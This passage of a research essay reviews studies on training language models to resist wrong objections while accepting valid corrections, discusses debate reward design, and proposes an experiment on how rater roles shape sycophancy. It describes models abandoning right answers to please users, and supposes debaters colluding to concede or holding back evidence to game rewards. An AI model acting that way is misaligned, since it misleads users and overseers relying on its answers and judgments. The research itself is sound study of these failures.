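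Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models both to resist persuasion and to accept it. Two small models discussed trivia questions, and the team branched each conversation at every turn to see where different replies would lead. A reply scored a point if its answer was right, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it. Pairs of replies with different scores became the training data, and the team discarded some examples of resisting persuasion so that they didn't outnumber the examples of accepting it.

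The table shows how often Llama 3.1 70B gave the right answer in new conversations of the same kind.

| Training | Model right, challenger wrong | Model wrong, challenger right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Only accepting persuasion | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Only resisting persuasion | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both, in balance | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training the model only to resist challenges left it almost unable to accept corrections. It also didn't make the model better at resisting, partly because some runs produced a model that refused to answer. In a separate analysis of the 8-billion-parameter model after balanced training, almost all its changes of mind could be predicted from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the challenger's answer. How confident the challenger sounded had no significant effect.

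Later results are less encouraging. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models to resist a user who gave no evidence, to accept a reference note that supported the right answer, or to do both. They tested each model on four question sets. Training Llama 3.1 8B only to resist pressure made it yield 32.9 percentage points less often on a fact-checking set, but also made it correct its mistakes 48.9 to 53.7 points less often. Training for both goals failed to improve both in seven of the 16 combinations of model and question set. They found that the same internal components drive much of both behaviours, which may explain why the two are hard to separate.

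Their untrained models also treated the same note differently depending on who supplied it. They corrected 7 to 15 percentage points fewer of their mistakes when the user presented the note as her own claim than when it appeared as a reference note. To respond correctly whoever objects, a model would have to give more weight to the user's evidence and less to her unsupported insistence.

### Equal penalties for capitulation and stubbornness

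*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) uses a reward that accounts for both errors. A model answers a question, then argues against its own answer in a separate context, without the answer key. It returns to its first role, judges whether the objection is right and gives a final answer. A program checks the first answer, the judgment and the final answer.

With their weights, a model that was right gets a reward of 2.4 for rejecting a wrong objection and 0.5 for giving in to it. A model that was wrong gets 1.4 for accepting a right objection and −0.5 for rejecting it, so the right response gets 1.9 more in both cases.

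Two models were tested on 327 questions against 17 challengers, including each model's own critique and 15 other models. The table shows how often each model ended on the right answer, before and after training.

| Model | Model right, challenger wrong | Model wrong, challenger right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3% → 88.9% | 84.1% → 53.3% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 25.1% → 89.5% | 93.2% → 55.4% |

The models became much better at defending right answers, but they also rejected nearly half of the valid corrections. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often the model is right when someone objects. If exactly one side is right, Qwen gains 35.6 points when it is right and loses 30.8 when the user is, so it improves overall only if it is right in more than 46% of disputes. For Gemma the threshold is 37%. If users object mainly when they have spotted a mistake, a model could fall below its threshold.

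Still, the training made the models more selective about when to keep their answers, as well as more stubborn. Before training, the odds that Qwen kept its answer were 6.0 times as high when it was right as when the challenger was right. Training raised this ratio to 9.1, and raised Gemma's from 4.6 to 10.6. A model that ignored every objection would have a ratio of 1.

Models rewarded only for their first answer gave slightly better first answers than the untrained models but handled the objections slightly worse. Running the whole exchange but still rewarding only the first answer didn't help either, so the reward has to cover what the model does after the objection.

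It isn't clear why equal penalties produced such lopsided results. A model arguing against its own wrong answer may rarely find the right one, in which case training included too few sound objections. The method also needs answers that a program can check, which leaves out most advice and every dispute about values. All the challengers were models that gave arguments, so the results don't show how the trained models would respond to a person who just insists.

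### Paying a debater to concede

Debate could reward sound concessions by letting debaters choose their side, as Irving and colleagues wanted from the start. Both debaters could then argue for the same answer, so the rules wouldn't force either to lie, and the judge could punish misleading statements that the opponent exposed.

The debaters that Carro and colleagues tested won more often when defending their own prior view, but they often dropped it to suit the judge. If both debaters choose the same answer, neither will look for its flaws.

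The rules could also reward a debater for conceding. If persisting in a wrong answer wins 30% of the time, conceding must earn more than 0.3 of a win to be the better choice. A credit of 0.4 would be enough, but it would also tempt a debater to concede a right answer if it expected to win only 35% of the time, perhaps because the evidence is hard to explain. The credit works only if it is larger than a wrong answer's chance of winning and smaller than a right answer's.

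Judges in Michael and colleagues' human debates were right 84% of the time, so any credit between 0.16 and 0.84 would have met that condition on average. Gemma 3 4B was right only 47.5% of the time when it judged debates. With that judge, a credit of 0.5 would reward debaters for giving up right answers and for continuing to defend wrong ones.

It also matters where the credit for conceding comes from. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) models debate as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Adding a credit of 0.4 on top of the winner's full reward would raise the total reward to 1.4 for a conceded debate, compared with 1 for a contested one. Two copies of a model that train together might then learn to concede quickly, whoever is right. Taking the credit out of the winner's reward avoids this but leaves the winner with 0.6. A debater with a 70%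 chance of winning has an expected reward of 0.7 if the debate continues, so it might hold back evidence that would make its opponent concede.

Other protocols don't force a model to concede everything or nothing. In prover-estimator debate, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on, one model breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other assigns a probability to each, so the second can accept some and doubt others. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes a protocol in which honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. These are mathematical results about ideal play, and trained models may not learn to play that way.

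### Testing the claim directly

A direct test would train copies of one model on the same disputes and change only who rates the replies. The best starting point is a version with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, such as those Yang and colleagues studied. Tülu 3 abandoned about half of its right answers at that stage, so preference training could raise or lower that rate.

Participants would first answer factual questions themselves, then object whenever the model's answer differed from theirs. This way they would believe their objections, some of which would be right and some wrong. For each objection, the researchers would prepare one reply that concedes and one that persists, similar in length and tone. Three groups would then choose between the same two replies:

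| Rater | What the rater reads |
|---|---|
| The disputing user | her own question and objection, with both replies |
| An outside reader | the same exchange, written by a stranger |
| The judge of a debate | the same text, laid out as a debate between the model and the objector |

Each group would get the same amount of time, have no access to the correct answers, and contribute the same number of ratings. The researchers would train a separate copy on each set of ratings, with the same method and the same other data. They would have to remove the debate layout before training so that all three copies received identical prompts. A fourth copy could receive the verdict on its answer as its reward, as in real debate training, to show whether the judge's role or the win-or-lose payoff matters more.

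The researchers would then give every copy new disputes with the same first answers and objections. They would report separately how often each copy abandons right answers and how often it corrects wrong ones, and grade how confident the replies sound. The objections should come from the user, a friend she quotes and a named opponent in a transcript. Reply length needs to be the same for every copy, because *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the balance between capitulation and self-correction depends on how much a model can write before answering.

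Detecting a five-point difference between two independent groups takes about 1,570 disputes per group if the rates are near 50%. Right and wrong first answers would each require that many, though using the same disputes for every copy should reduce the number. Each copy also needs several training runs, because results can vary between runs. In Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' experiment, the 70B model trained only to resist had a standard deviation of 16.5 points between runs in how often it kept right answers.

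If the claim is correct, the copy trained on users' ratings should give up more right answers and accept more corrections than the copy trained on the judge's ratings, and the judge's copy should sound more confident. If all three copies behave alike, the rater's role matters little. If the users' copy also gives in more often to a quoted friend or a named opponent, the effect isn't specific to users. A group of raters teaches good judgement only if its copy abandons fewer right answers and corrects more wrong ones than the starting model.
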